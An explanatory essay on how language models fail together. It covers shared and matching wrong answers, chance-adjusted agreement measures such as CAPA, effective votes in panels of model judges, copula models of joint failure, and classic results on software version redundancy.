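Good models produce few failures, which makes all these measures hard to estimate. The conditional failure probability depends only on the items that A gets wrong. If B shares 40 of A's 100 failures, the estimate is 0.40, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.50. If A fails on only 10 of 1,000 items and B shares 4 of those failures, the estimate is still 0.40, but the interval is about 0.17 to 0.69. Collecting 100 failures at that rate would take about 10,000 items. Bootstrap intervals for kappa also widen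 when failures are few.

Finding no joint failures in a sample also does not show that the joint failure rate is zero. If two models both fail on a share q of items, the chance of seeing no joint failure in n items is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit on q of about 3 / n, or 0.9% for 330 items.

Suppose models A and B each failed on 16 of those 330 items, but never on the same item. If their failures were independent, this would happen 44% of the time, so the result is consistent with independence. It is also consistent with B failing on as many as 17% of the items A gets wrong, more than three times B's overall failure rate of 5%.

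The same reasoning applies to groups of models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 52 models on 130 multiple-choice science questions and found none that every model got wrong. By a slightly stricter calculation, the true joint failure rate could still be as high as 3%. In a test of 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, all the models failed on 17 problems, a rate of 5.2% with an interval of 3.0% to 8.1%.

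To show with 95% confidence that two models fail together on at most one item in 10,000, evaluators need to test about 30,000 items without a joint failure. A single joint failure raises the requirement to about 47,000. For 99% confidence, Littlewood and colleagues put the requirement at 46,000 tests with no failures. Engineers completed a test of that kind for the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor.

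If each model fails on at most 1% of items and the failures are independent, both fail on at most one in 10,000. Checking the individual rates by the method of Gottschalk and colleagues would take only about 370 items per model, but independence would also have to be established. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that, even if the true correlation is zero, roughly 27,000 items are needed to show that phi is below 0.01, almost as many as are needed to test joint failure directly. A phi of 0.01 would already double the joint failure rate to two in 10,000.

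The shortcut saves so little because evidence about correlation comes mostly from joint failures, and two independent models that each fail on 1% of items would fail together on only about three items in 27,000. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) assesses ways to reduce the test driving that automated cars need. It similarly concludes that the saving from redundant sensors depends heavily on how independent the sensors are.

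A test can also fail to detect a correlation because it includes too few items. Nogueira and colleagues calculate how many standard deviations the number of shared failures lies from the number expected under independence. This z-score equals phi × √(n − 1), so it depends on the number of items as well as the strength of the correlation. For the four-cell table, the z-score is 12.4, above the usual significance threshold of about 2.

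If two models each fail on 5% of items and have a true phi of 0.1, they fail together almost three times as often as independent models would. But on 330 items the expected z-score is only about 1.8, so the test would miss the correlation more than half the time. A non-significant result therefore supports relying on a backup only if the upper end of the interval for the conditional failure probability is also low enough.

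## When two models give the same wrong answer

The co-failure rate does not depend on which wrong answers the models gave. This matters when people have no answer key and can only compare the answers. They can tell that at least one model has failed if the wrong answers differ, but a shared wrong answer looks like confirmation that both models are right.

Suppose the 1,000 items in the four-cell table are questions with four options, and A and B choose the same wrong option on 24 of their 40 joint failures. They then agree on 884 items, 860 right and 24 wrong, so 2.7% of the agreed answers are wrong. If all 40 wrong answers matched, that figure would be 4.4%. If none matched, every agreed answer would be right. Kappa and phi are 0.39 in all three cases.

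When a question has only two possible answers, two models that both get it wrong must give the same answer. In true-or-false tests by Gorbett and colleagues, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their text outputs were false.

### The chance of a matching wrong answer

Agreement when both are wrong is the share of joint failures on which the models give the same wrong answer. For A and B it is 24 / 40, or 60%.

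Two models can give the same wrong answer by chance. A question with K options has K − 1 wrong ones. If both models are wrong and each picks a wrong option at random, they match with probability 1 / (K − 1), which is 33% for four options and 11% for ten.

This baseline is too low when one wrong option is more tempting than the others. Suppose models that get a four-option question wrong choose the three wrong options 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. Two such models choosing independently would give the same wrong answer with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54. Agreement of 60% is then only slightly above chance, although nearly twice the simple baseline. Test writers often build tempting options from common mistakes.

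Tieman and Markou allow for tempting wrong options by estimating a baseline from other models. For each pair, they take the wrong answers that the remaining 36 models gave to a question and calculate how often two of those would match. A pair scores above zero only if it shares wrong answers more often than this baseline predicts. However, mistakes that nearly all models learned from similar training data also raise the baseline, so the score misses them. The score is good for finding pairs that are unusually alike, but someone who relies on agreement as confirmation needs the uncorrected rate, because a shared mistake misleads them whatever its cause.

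Models may also prefer certain answer letters. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that two OpenAI models chose option D only about 15% of the time, even when the options were shuffled. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that letter preference was the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models, apart from overall skill. But that pattern depended on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so letter preference probably explains little of the agreement between stronger models.

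### Which models share wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of matching wrong answers. It used existing answers from two public leaderboards, which rank models by test score. Stanford's HELM supplied answers from 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. Hugging Face, a site that hosts openly downloadable models, supplied answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options.

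On HELM, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a simple baseline of 33%. On Hugging Face, they did so 42% of the time, compared with a baseline of 13%. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM exceeded the baseline. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

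They then used regression to estimate how much each shared feature adds to agreement when the others stay fixed. A shared developer added 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. A shared architecture added 8 points on Hugging Face (HELM includes many commercial models whose architecture is not public). Models of similar size also agreed more. Many of the Hugging Face models are users' adaptations of a few companies' models, so two with the same architecture may have started from the same trained model, and the architecture effect may partly reflect shared training.

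Accuracy also predicted agreement, even between models from different developers. The table gives the regressions' predicted agreement for such pairs. The Hugging Face pairs also have different architectures. "Above" and "below" mean one standard deviation above or below average accuracy. The last two columns show matching wrong answers as a share of all items that at least one model gets wrong. For A and B, this share is 24 / 140, or 17%.

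| Accuracy of the pair | HELM, both wrong | Hugging Face, both wrong | HELM, at least one wrong | Hugging Face, at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both above | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| One above, one below | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Both below | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.26 |

On HELM, accurate models share more wrong answers by either measure. The Hugging Face result is weaker. Accurate pairs agree somewhat more when both are wrong, but matching wrong answers make up no larger a share of the items with at least one error than they do for inaccurate pairs. Models of similar accuracy agree more than models of different accuracy, whether that accuracy is high or low. The effect may be weaker partly because Kim and colleagues chose the Hugging Face models from the 500 most accurate on the leaderboard, so their accuracy varied less.

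In their third dataset, twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, on a scale of 1 to 10, instead of choosing among options. The models rated 1,800 pairs of résumés and jobs. The researchers rated 450 of these pairs themselves and treated the difference between a model's rating and theirs as the model's error. These errors had a correlation of about 0.65 for typical models from different companies. Some of this correlation comes from the method, which subtracts the same human rating from both models' ratings. If the human rating for one pair was unusually low, every model's rating of it will appear too high.

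Matching wrong answers also distort grading when one model's answers serve as the key for another. If B grades A in the example, A gets credit for the 24 wrong answers they share but loses credit on the 40 items where only A is right, so its measured accuracy is 88.4% instead of 90%. A model much weaker than its grader is rarely right where the grader is wrong, so it loses little and gains from the shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that graders on HELM generally overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially when both came from the same company.

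### Adding answer probabilities

Kappa treats any two wrong answers as agreement, even if they differ, and ignores how confident the models were. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), which has the same overall form as kappa but uses the probability each model gives to each option.

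An invented test of two questions shows how it works. Each question has three options, and X is always correct.

| | Model 1: X, Y, Z | Model 2: X, Y, Z |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Question 2 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |

Both models favour the right answer on the first question. On the second they favour different wrong answers.

The calculation starts with the observed overlap, which is the probability that the models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. For each question, this means multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option and adding the products:

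- Question 1: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.59
- Question 2: 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17

The average, 0.38, is the observed agreement.

The next step is to calculate the agreement expected by chance. Model 1 gives the correct option an average probability of 0.5, and Model 2 gives it 0.4. Two independent models with those averages would both be right with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and both be wrong with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Goel and colleagues assume that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, so with two wrong options, half of those joint errors would match. Expected agreement is therefore 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35.

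The last step divides the excess of 0.03 by 1 − 0.35, the same rescaling that kappa uses. CAPA is 0.03 / 0.65, or 0.05, so the models agree barely more than they would by chance. Kappa for the same data is 1, because both models are right on the first question and wrong on the second. If Model 2 swapped its probabilities for Y and Z on the second question, both models would favour the same wrong answer, and CAPA would rise to 0.37 while kappa stayed at 1.

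CAPA depends on confidence as well as similarity. Model 1 compared with an exact copy of itself scores only 0.36, since two draws from the same uncertain model often differ. A low score can therefore result from low confidence, and two pairs of models with equally similar preferences can score differently because one pair is more confident.

Another practical difficulty is that many commercial models return an answer without its probabilities. Goel and colleagues suggest giving the chosen option a probability of 1 and the others 0. In the example, this makes CAPA 0.20 when the wrong answers differ and 1 when they match. Repeated sampling can recover some of the lost information. Tieman and Markou sampled each model five times per question and compared every answer from one with every answer from the other, which estimates the same kind of overlap.

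Computed without probabilities, CAPA for A and B is 0.31. It would still be 0.17 if none of their 40 joint failures matched, because A and B are also both right more often than independent models would be. CAPA therefore measures general similarity. The count of matching wrong answers is more useful to someone who only wants to know how often agreement hides an error. With just two answer options, CAPA without probabilities is identical to kappa.

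Goel and colleagues also used CAPA to study grading. Nine models judged other models' free-form answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama had scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41%.

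### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models on two collections of difficult questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. Similarity rose with accuracy on both collections, including in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro and most of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks.

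This result supports Kim and colleagues' finding but is not fully independent of it, because both studies used data from the same Hugging Face leaderboard.

We should expect some increase even if better models have no special tendency to reason similarly. The weakest models do little better than guessing on these tests, and guesses match only by chance. Better models guess less, so more of their errors come from misunderstandings that other models can share. The increase could therefore be steep among weak models but level off among strong ones.

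Higher confidence may also contribute to the rise, since it would raise CAPA. The rise was steeper among models trained to follow instructions, which Goel and colleagues found were overconfident. They suggest that these models resemble each other because their developers used similar training data. But confidence can't fully explain the rise, because similarity also rose when they ignored the probabilities and when they used kappa.

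Another measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, showed no clear pattern and varied widely. It is a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities, but Goel and colleagues prefer CAPA because this distance doesn't correct for accuracy. Without that correction, however, accurate models should look more alike, so the lack of a clear pattern counts somewhat against the upward trend described above.

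A different explanation is that better models fail mainly on harder questions, where wrong options may be more tempting. Goel and colleagues grouped questions by how many models answered them correctly, and found that similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest ones. That makes difficulty a less likely cause, but CAPA's chance term still assumes that each model is equally likely to get any question right and that no wrong option is more tempting than another. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that accurate models may prefer wrong answers that are closer to being right, and other researchers have since re-analysed both datasets to account for question difficulty. Errors in the answer key could also produce the trend, since two good models would agree on a right answer that the key marks wrong.

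Changing the architecture seems to help little. Goel and colleagues compared Falcon3 Mamba, which is not a transformer, with transformers of similar size and accuracy. Among the instruction-trained versions, its CAPA was 0.11 with a transformer from the same developer and about 0.06 with transformers from Meta and Mistral. The developer's transformer had higher scores with those two models, 0.17 and 0.16. Among versions without instruction training, those last two scores were only 0.04 and 0.02. In this small comparison, instruction training made a larger difference than architecture did.

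Better models may share fewer mistakes in total, even if the mistakes they make are more similar. In an invented example, two weak models both fail on 25% of items and give the same wrong answer on half of those, while two strong models both fail on 8% and give the same wrong answer on three-quarters of those. The strong pair therefore shares a wrong answer on 6% of all items, compared with 12.5% for the weak pair. People may check agreed answers less carefully as models improve, which is dangerous because the remaining errors are harder to find by comparing the models' answers.

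### Newer models and other kinds of question

In both studies, the newest models from major developers, including Llama 3.3, date from late 2024. More recent work confirms that models share wrong answers but provides little evidence about whether the best models share the most.

Ding compared GPT-4.1, from 2025, with three later Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions, each with four options. The comparison used each model's most common answer over repeated attempts.

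| Claude model | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% |

The excess was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. Ding's baseline accounts for each model's preferred letters but not for some wrong options being more tempting than others, which could explain much of the excess. Each pair had only 12 to 15 shared errors, so the differences between the Claude models are too uncertain to show whether the excess changes with model accuracy.

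Tieman and Markou used newer models too, including GPT-5.6, and many more questions. But their main analysis held accuracy fixed to isolate other differences between models, so it doesn't test whether better models make more similar errors. They also note that several of their tests had become too easy for the stronger models, which left few errors to compare.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and reports a higher figure. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This may not be comparable with the 60% on HELM, which is an average over pairs of models. If 87% of the failing models choose one option, for instance, two of them picked at random would match only about 76% to 77% of the time.

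All these figures come from multiple-choice tests, where wrong answers are more likely to match because there are few to choose from. The simple baseline corrects for the number of options, and the excess over it was proportionally larger with ten options than with four. But the options may still lead a model to a mistake it would not have made without them. On competition mathematics problems, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, Ding found that even confident errors were often scattered over different numbers. Two models that often share wrong answers on a multiple-choice test may therefore share fewer when they have to produce their own answers.

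Forecasting questions can test for shared errors without giving models a list of options. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared probability forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. As with the résumés, part of the correlation can come from the method. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome, two forecasters who always say 50% have perfectly correlated errors, even if they have never shared information. The comparison with human forecasters is informative only if their errors were calculated the same way on similar questions.

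## From pairs to groups of models

Many systems combine more than two models, and pairwise figures do not determine how often a whole group fails. The *all-wrong rate*, beta, is the share of items on which every model in the group fails. For two models it equals the co-failure rate, but for larger groups evaluators have to count it directly.

Suppose three models, A, B and C, each fail on half of all items, and every pair fails together on a quarter of them. Each pair is then independent, since 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. At least three patterns of failure fit this description. The table gives the share of items in each row.

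| Models that fail | Fully independent | Always an even number | Always an odd number |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Only A | 1/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Only B | 1/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Only C | 1/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Only A and B | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Only A and C | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Only B and C | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| All three | 1/8 | 0 | 1/4 |

Phi and kappa are 0 for every pair in every column, but the all-wrong rate is 1/8, 0 or 1/4, depending on the column. In the last column, A's failure alone gives no information about C, but whenever A and B both fail, C fails too. Chen uses the even and odd patterns to prove that pairwise correlations cannot determine beta for three or more models.

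### A ceiling on combined accuracy

Most methods of combining models return one member's answer. A vote returns the most common answer, a router picks one model for each item, and a cascade runs a cheap model first, then a stronger one if the first answer seems unreliable. Chen points out that no such rule can be right on more than 1 − beta of the items, because every member is wrong on the rest.

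Choosing among the models' answers can therefore raise accuracy above that of the best single model by at most that model's failure rate minus beta. In the earlier four-cell table, B fails on 8% of items and both models fail on 4%, so choosing between their answers could raise accuracy from 92% to at most 96%. This limit does not apply to a rule that composes a new answer, for example by joining correct steps from different models.

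Reaching the ceiling, the share of items that at least one model gets right, would require knowing which model is right on each item, and a vote can fall far short of it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of 305 four-option questions. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%, and a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%.

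The study attributes the vote's performance to shared errors and concludes that voting does not help. Shared errors matter, but so does the range of ability in the group, since the weakest model was right on only 57.7% of questions and its vote counted as much as Gemini's. Voting was still more accurate than 11 of the 15 models and beat the models' average accuracy by about 10 percentage points, so it would have helped someone who did not know which model to trust.

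Fifteen models guessing independently among four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time, so the 98.4% does not by itself support the study's conclusion that the models collectively know the answer. A low all-wrong rate on multiple-choice questions can come partly from lucky guesses, which no voting rule could identify.

Not all five of the questions that every model missed are clear failures, either. One depended on a government resolution that the prompt did not include, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a contested legal doctrine. On the other two, the right option was "both" or "none", and the models tended to prefer a more concrete answer.

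### The effective number of votes

Each extra model adds less to a vote when its errors overlap with those of the others. The *effective number of votes*, which reflects this loss, is the number of independent voters that would carry as much information as the group.

The derivation starts from the average of k models' failure records. Suppose each record has variance v. The variance of their sum contains k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, which average v × mean phi. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

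variance of the average = v × (1 + (k − 1) × mean phi) / k

The average of n independent records would have variance v / n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives:

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean phi)

A group of k models has k effective votes if mean phi is 0 and one if mean phi is 1. Models A and B in the four-cell table have a phi of 0.39, so together they have 2 / 1.39, or 1.44, effective votes. As k grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1 / (mean phi), so a thousand models with a mean phi of 0.39 would have about 2.6.

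The formula comes from survey research, where a pollster usually learns less from interviewing ten neighbours than from interviewing ten strangers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine language models acting as judges. The models came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, a task known as natural language inference. Earlier researchers had collected 100 human labels for each pair, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

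Individual judges failed on 28% to 36% of items. Their mean phi was 0.391, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent votes (its "effective votes"), with an interval of 2.07 to 2.31. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, about the same as the best single judge at 71.8%, while Kohli's simulation of independent voters predicted about 94%. Groups of five judges already had 1.96 effective votes on average, so the last four judges added only 0.22. Using different suppliers gave little protection here too, since the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a phi of 0.603.

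All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. On 29 of those items, they also chose the same wrong label. The panel was unanimous on 319 items in total, so about one in 11 of its unanimous verdicts was wrong. Some of the 51 shared errors are debatable, because on 22 of those items fewer than half of the people had chosen the label Kohli counted as correct.

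### Difficulty, people and better voting rules

Some items are hard for everyone, and that alone would make the judges' errors correlate. Kohli used disagreement among the 100 people to measure difficulty and divided the items into three levels. In the simulation behind the 94% prediction, each judge votes independently but makes the mistakes it usually makes on items with the same difficulty and correct label. Accounting for difficulty this way explained only 6.8% of the gap between predicted and actual accuracy, or 13.5% with ten levels.

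Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, which keeps the judge's failure rate but removes any link to the other judges' errors except shared difficulty. Over 10,000 shuffles, mean phi averaged 0.060 and always stayed far below 0.391. Both checks assume that people and models find the same items hard. An item that is clear to people but hard for every model counts as easy in these checks, so difficulty may still explain part of the remaining correlation.

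People appear to be more independent. Kohli estimates that ten human labels per item are worth 5.79 independent votes, which corresponds to a mean phi of about 0.08. On two other inference datasets, the human figures were 4.78 and 4.03, compared with 2.35 and 2.48 for the models. But Kohli drew the ten labels for each item from pooled human responses, so they don't represent a panel of ten people who each answered every question. The comparison also favours people because the most common label in that same pool counts as correct, so people can never agree on a wrong answer in the way that nine models can.

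A majority vote counts every judge equally, so a rule that accounts for each judge's reliability might do better. Kohli tried the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates reliability from the pattern of the judges' answers, without an answer key. It scored 70.7%, slightly worse than the majority vote, perhaps because judges that share errors agree with one another and so appear reliable. Weighting judges by their accuracy on items with known answers gave 72.2%.

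Kohli also chose weights that reduce correlated error, which gave 72.4% accuracy on the main test but lowered accuracy on another dataset from 88.7% to 86.2%. With this unstable method excluded, no rule closed more than 11% of the gap to the independent prediction on any of four tasks. The table compares the plain vote on each task.

| Task | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
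|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI, the main test) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs from image captions (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two responses (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge has an advantage in this comparison because Kohli used the answer key to identify it. Someone without the key could not be sure of picking the best judge.

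### A hidden factor shared by every model

The effective number of votes measures how much a group's errors overlap, but predicting how often three, five or all of its members will fail together requires a model of the whole group. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) uses a Gaussian copula, a standard way of linking variables through correlated normal distributions.

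In their account, each model has a hidden score on each item and fails when the score falls below a threshold. The threshold is set so that the model fails at its observed rate. In the simplest version, every pair of scores has the same correlation, rho, and each score has two parts:

hidden score = √rho × shared factor + √(1 − rho) × the model's own variation

Both parts follow a standard normal distribution. The shared factor has one value per item for the whole group, so a low value makes every model more likely to fail, as a hard question would.

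Turkmen and colleagues use this version to work out what happens in a very large group answering yes-or-no questions. For a given value of the shared factor, the models fail independently of one another, so the share that fails settles at a fixed proportion. The vote is wrong whenever that proportion exceeds one half. If each model has failure rate p, below one half, the vote's error rate approaches:

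Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) / √rho)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For models that each fail on 20% of items, a rho of 0.55 gives a limit of about 13%. The limit falls to 3% at a rho of 0.2 and rises to 19% at 0.9, where even an unlimited number of models would hardly improve on one. Turkmen and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, no other way of combining the models' answers can get below the limit.

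In this model, by contrast, the all-wrong rate falls towards zero as the group grows, because each member's own variation gives it some chance of success on even the hardest items. A large group can therefore have almost no items that every member misses, while its vote can still be wrong on 13% of all items.

Turkmen and colleagues tested the copula by asking 12 models to judge whether proposed answers to medical questions were correct, using 8,366 items. They set each pair's correlation to match how often that pair failed together. The fitted copula's predictions of how many models would fail on each item closely matched the data. This match is informative because they had fitted the copula only to pairs of models.

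A copula fitted to pairs can still badly understate joint failure when every model fails on some of the same items. Suppose nine models all fail on 5% of items, and on the rest each fails independently 20% of the time. Each pair then has a phi of only 0.17. All nine models fail together on 5.0% of items, but a one-factor copula that reproduces every pair's co-failure rate predicts about 0.3%.

Chen proves that this error grows with the size of the group. Adding a model lowers the copula's predicted all-wrong rate, but the true rate never falls below the share of items that any model would get wrong. Missing documents, like the resolution in the Colombian-law test, or wrong answer keys could create such items. When Chen tested 67 models on mathematics problems, all 67 failed together about 2.5 times as often as a one-factor copula predicted, though grading errors could explain part of the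 excess.

Evaluators can also create a false excess by using phi as the value of rho, because phi is usually lower than the correlation between the hidden scores. When Chen made this substitution on the same mathematics problems, the apparent excess rose from 2.5 times to 32 times.

### Limits of the effective-votes figure

The formula uses only the mean of the pairwise correlations, so it can hide large differences between pairs. Suppose nine of ten models are exact copies of one another and the tenth is independent of them, with the same failure rate. Mean phi is 0.8, which gives 1.2 effective votes. That is correct for a plain vote, where the copies always outvote the tenth model, but the group still produces two independent answers, and a rule that weighted the copies as one model could use both.

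Kohli checked for this problem with a second estimate, based on the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations. This eigenvalue measures how strongly the judges vary together, and it would be 4.13 if every pair had a phi of 0.391. The actual value was 4.17, which gave an estimate of 2.16 votes, almost the same as the original 2.18. The mean phi is therefore a reasonable summary of that panel.

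The figure also depends on which items are in the test. Suppose nine judges never fail on easy items and each fail independently on half of the hard ones. On the hard items alone, they are worth nine votes. If half the test items are easy, phi rises to 1/3 for every pair and the panel is worth only 2.45 votes. In Kohli's data, the panel was worth 1.85 votes on sentence pairs that contradict each other and 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. The interval of 2.07 to 2.31 describes these judges on this mixture of items, and another test could give a value well outside it.

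Even a correct effective number of votes does not determine how accurate the vote is. On Kohli's four tasks, the effective number stayed between 2.0 and 2.5 while the panel's accuracy ranged from 72.0% to 92.7%. Individual accuracy explains much of that range, but the three-model example shows that even knowing both would not be enough. The group in that example has three effective votes in every column, yet if the items were yes-or-no questions, a majority vote would be right on 50% of them when failures are fully independent, 25% when they come in even numbers, and 75% when they come in odd numbers.

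The odd pattern has the most accurate majority vote despite having the highest all-wrong rate. Two failures are enough to lose a vote among three models, so a third failure on the same item doesn't change the result. When failures are concentrated on a few items, the majority is right on more of the others. A router that could recognise the right answer would do best with the even pattern, where at least one model always succeeds.

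Voting can still be useful when the effective number is low. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used seven models with three prompts each to check whether product descriptions supported claims such as a colour or size. The 21 resulting judges had a mean phi of 0.36 and were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Yet their majority vote matched the reference labels on 95.0% of 12,726 products, and no single judge did better.

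However, the reference labels favoured the vote. For 89% of products, Scarinci and colleagues accepted the existing label without review because the panel's majority agreed with it, so the vote could not be marked wrong on them. An expert who checked 400 of these labels overturned 12. The residual error rate that the researchers estimate from this check would put the vote's accuracy nearer 93%. The single judges' scores would change too, so the vote's advantage over them is uncertain.

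Changing which models are in a group may help more than enlarging it. Tieman and Markou considered all 501,942 possible sets of five from their 38 models and picked the 200 most diverse by their compression-based measure. A set gave an answer only when at least three of its models agreed. Compared with other sets of similar ability, the diverse sets gave about 10% fewer wrong answers but only slightly more correct ones. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from items where the diverse sets gave no answer instead of a wrong one.

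## Choosing the chance baseline: shared difficulty

Kappa, phi and the ratio to independence all measure joint failure against a *chance baseline*, the rate expected if failures were independent. So far this baseline has been the product of the two failure rates, which ignores differences in difficulty between items, even though those differences alone make models fail together.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. Both land tails on 26% of tosses (0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6²), not 25%, although neither coin affects the other.

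### Why separate versions fail together

Eckhardt and Lee studied programs that separate teams write to the same specification. They considered the population of all programs that programmers might write for a task, and defined θ(x) as the share that fail on input x. This is also the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on x. Littlewood and colleagues call it the difficulty of x.

Two teams that never communicate amount to two independent picks from that population. On any one input, both programs therefore fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), and the co-failure rate is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs. The average of a squared quantity always equals the square of its average plus its variance, so:

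p_AB = (mean θ)² + variance of θ

The mean of θ is the failure rate of a randomly picked program, so the first term is the familiar product of failure rates. That product omits the variance, which is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee think equal difficulty is unlikely in most applications.

The same reasoning applies to AI models. Suppose 10% of the items in a test are hard, and a randomly picked model fails each hard item with probability 0.5 and each other item with probability 0.01.

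- Mean θ: 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.059
- Mean θ²: 0.10 × 0.50² + 0.90 × 0.01² = 0.0251

Each model fails on 5.9% of items, so independent models would fail together on 0.059², or 0.35%, of them. Two randomly picked models fail together on 2.5%, about seven times as often. The difference, 0.0216, is the variance of θ.

The first model's failure is evidence that the item is hard. Only one item in ten is hard, but 85% of the first model's failures are on hard items, where the second model fails half the time. The second model's failure probability, given that the first has failed, is therefore 43%.

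Phi in this example is 0.0216 / 0.0555, or 0.39, the same as for models A and B in the four-cell table. A and B might have nothing in common except that the same items are hard for both. *Some remarks on hidden variables and the ERP paradox*, a work on the philosophy of physics, contains a theorem which implies that, for two models with equal failure rates, any phi of zero or more can come from a hidden variable, such as item difficulty, that affects both models identically. A negative phi rules out this explanation.

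Independence depends on how much difficulty varies across items, not on how high it is. If models had a 30% chance of failing on every item, two models would fail together on 9% of items, which is the product of their failure rates. If difficulty varies, the independence calculation can be far off even when difficulty is low. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented examples, about 99% of inputs cause no failures, and only 10% of programs fail on the hardest inputs. Each program fails on about two in 10,000 inputs. Their figures imply that two programs would fail together about 145 times as often as independent ones. A majority vote would need 17 programs to get its failure rate below one in a billion, while the independence calculation gives five.

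The formula gives an average over all possible pairs. A particular pair can have far fewer failures in common, or even none, so the formula does not replace counting joint failures.

### When different items are hard for each model

Using one θ for both versions assumes that the same process produced them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, gave each process its own difficulty function. For programs, a process might be a choice of language and testing method, and for AI models it might be a way of training. On a given item, a version from process A and a version from process B both fail with probability θ_A(x) × θ_B(x). Averaging over items gives:

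p_AB = mean θ_A × mean θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. It is negative when items that are hard for one process tend to be easy for the other, and this produces negative dependence between their failures.

Suppose each process fails with probability 0.5 on its own hardest 10% of items and 0.01 on the rest, as in the earlier example. The co-failure rate then depends on how many items are hard for both.

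| Share of A's hard items that are also hard for B | Co-failure rate | Ratio to independence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.51% | 7.2 |
| 50% | 1.31% | 3.8 |
| 10% | 0.35% | 1.0 |
| 0% | 0.11% | 0.3 |

Even when half of A's hard items are easy for B, the rate at which both fail is almost four times the product of their individual failure rates. Their failures are independent only if B's hard items are no more common among A's hard items than in the whole test.

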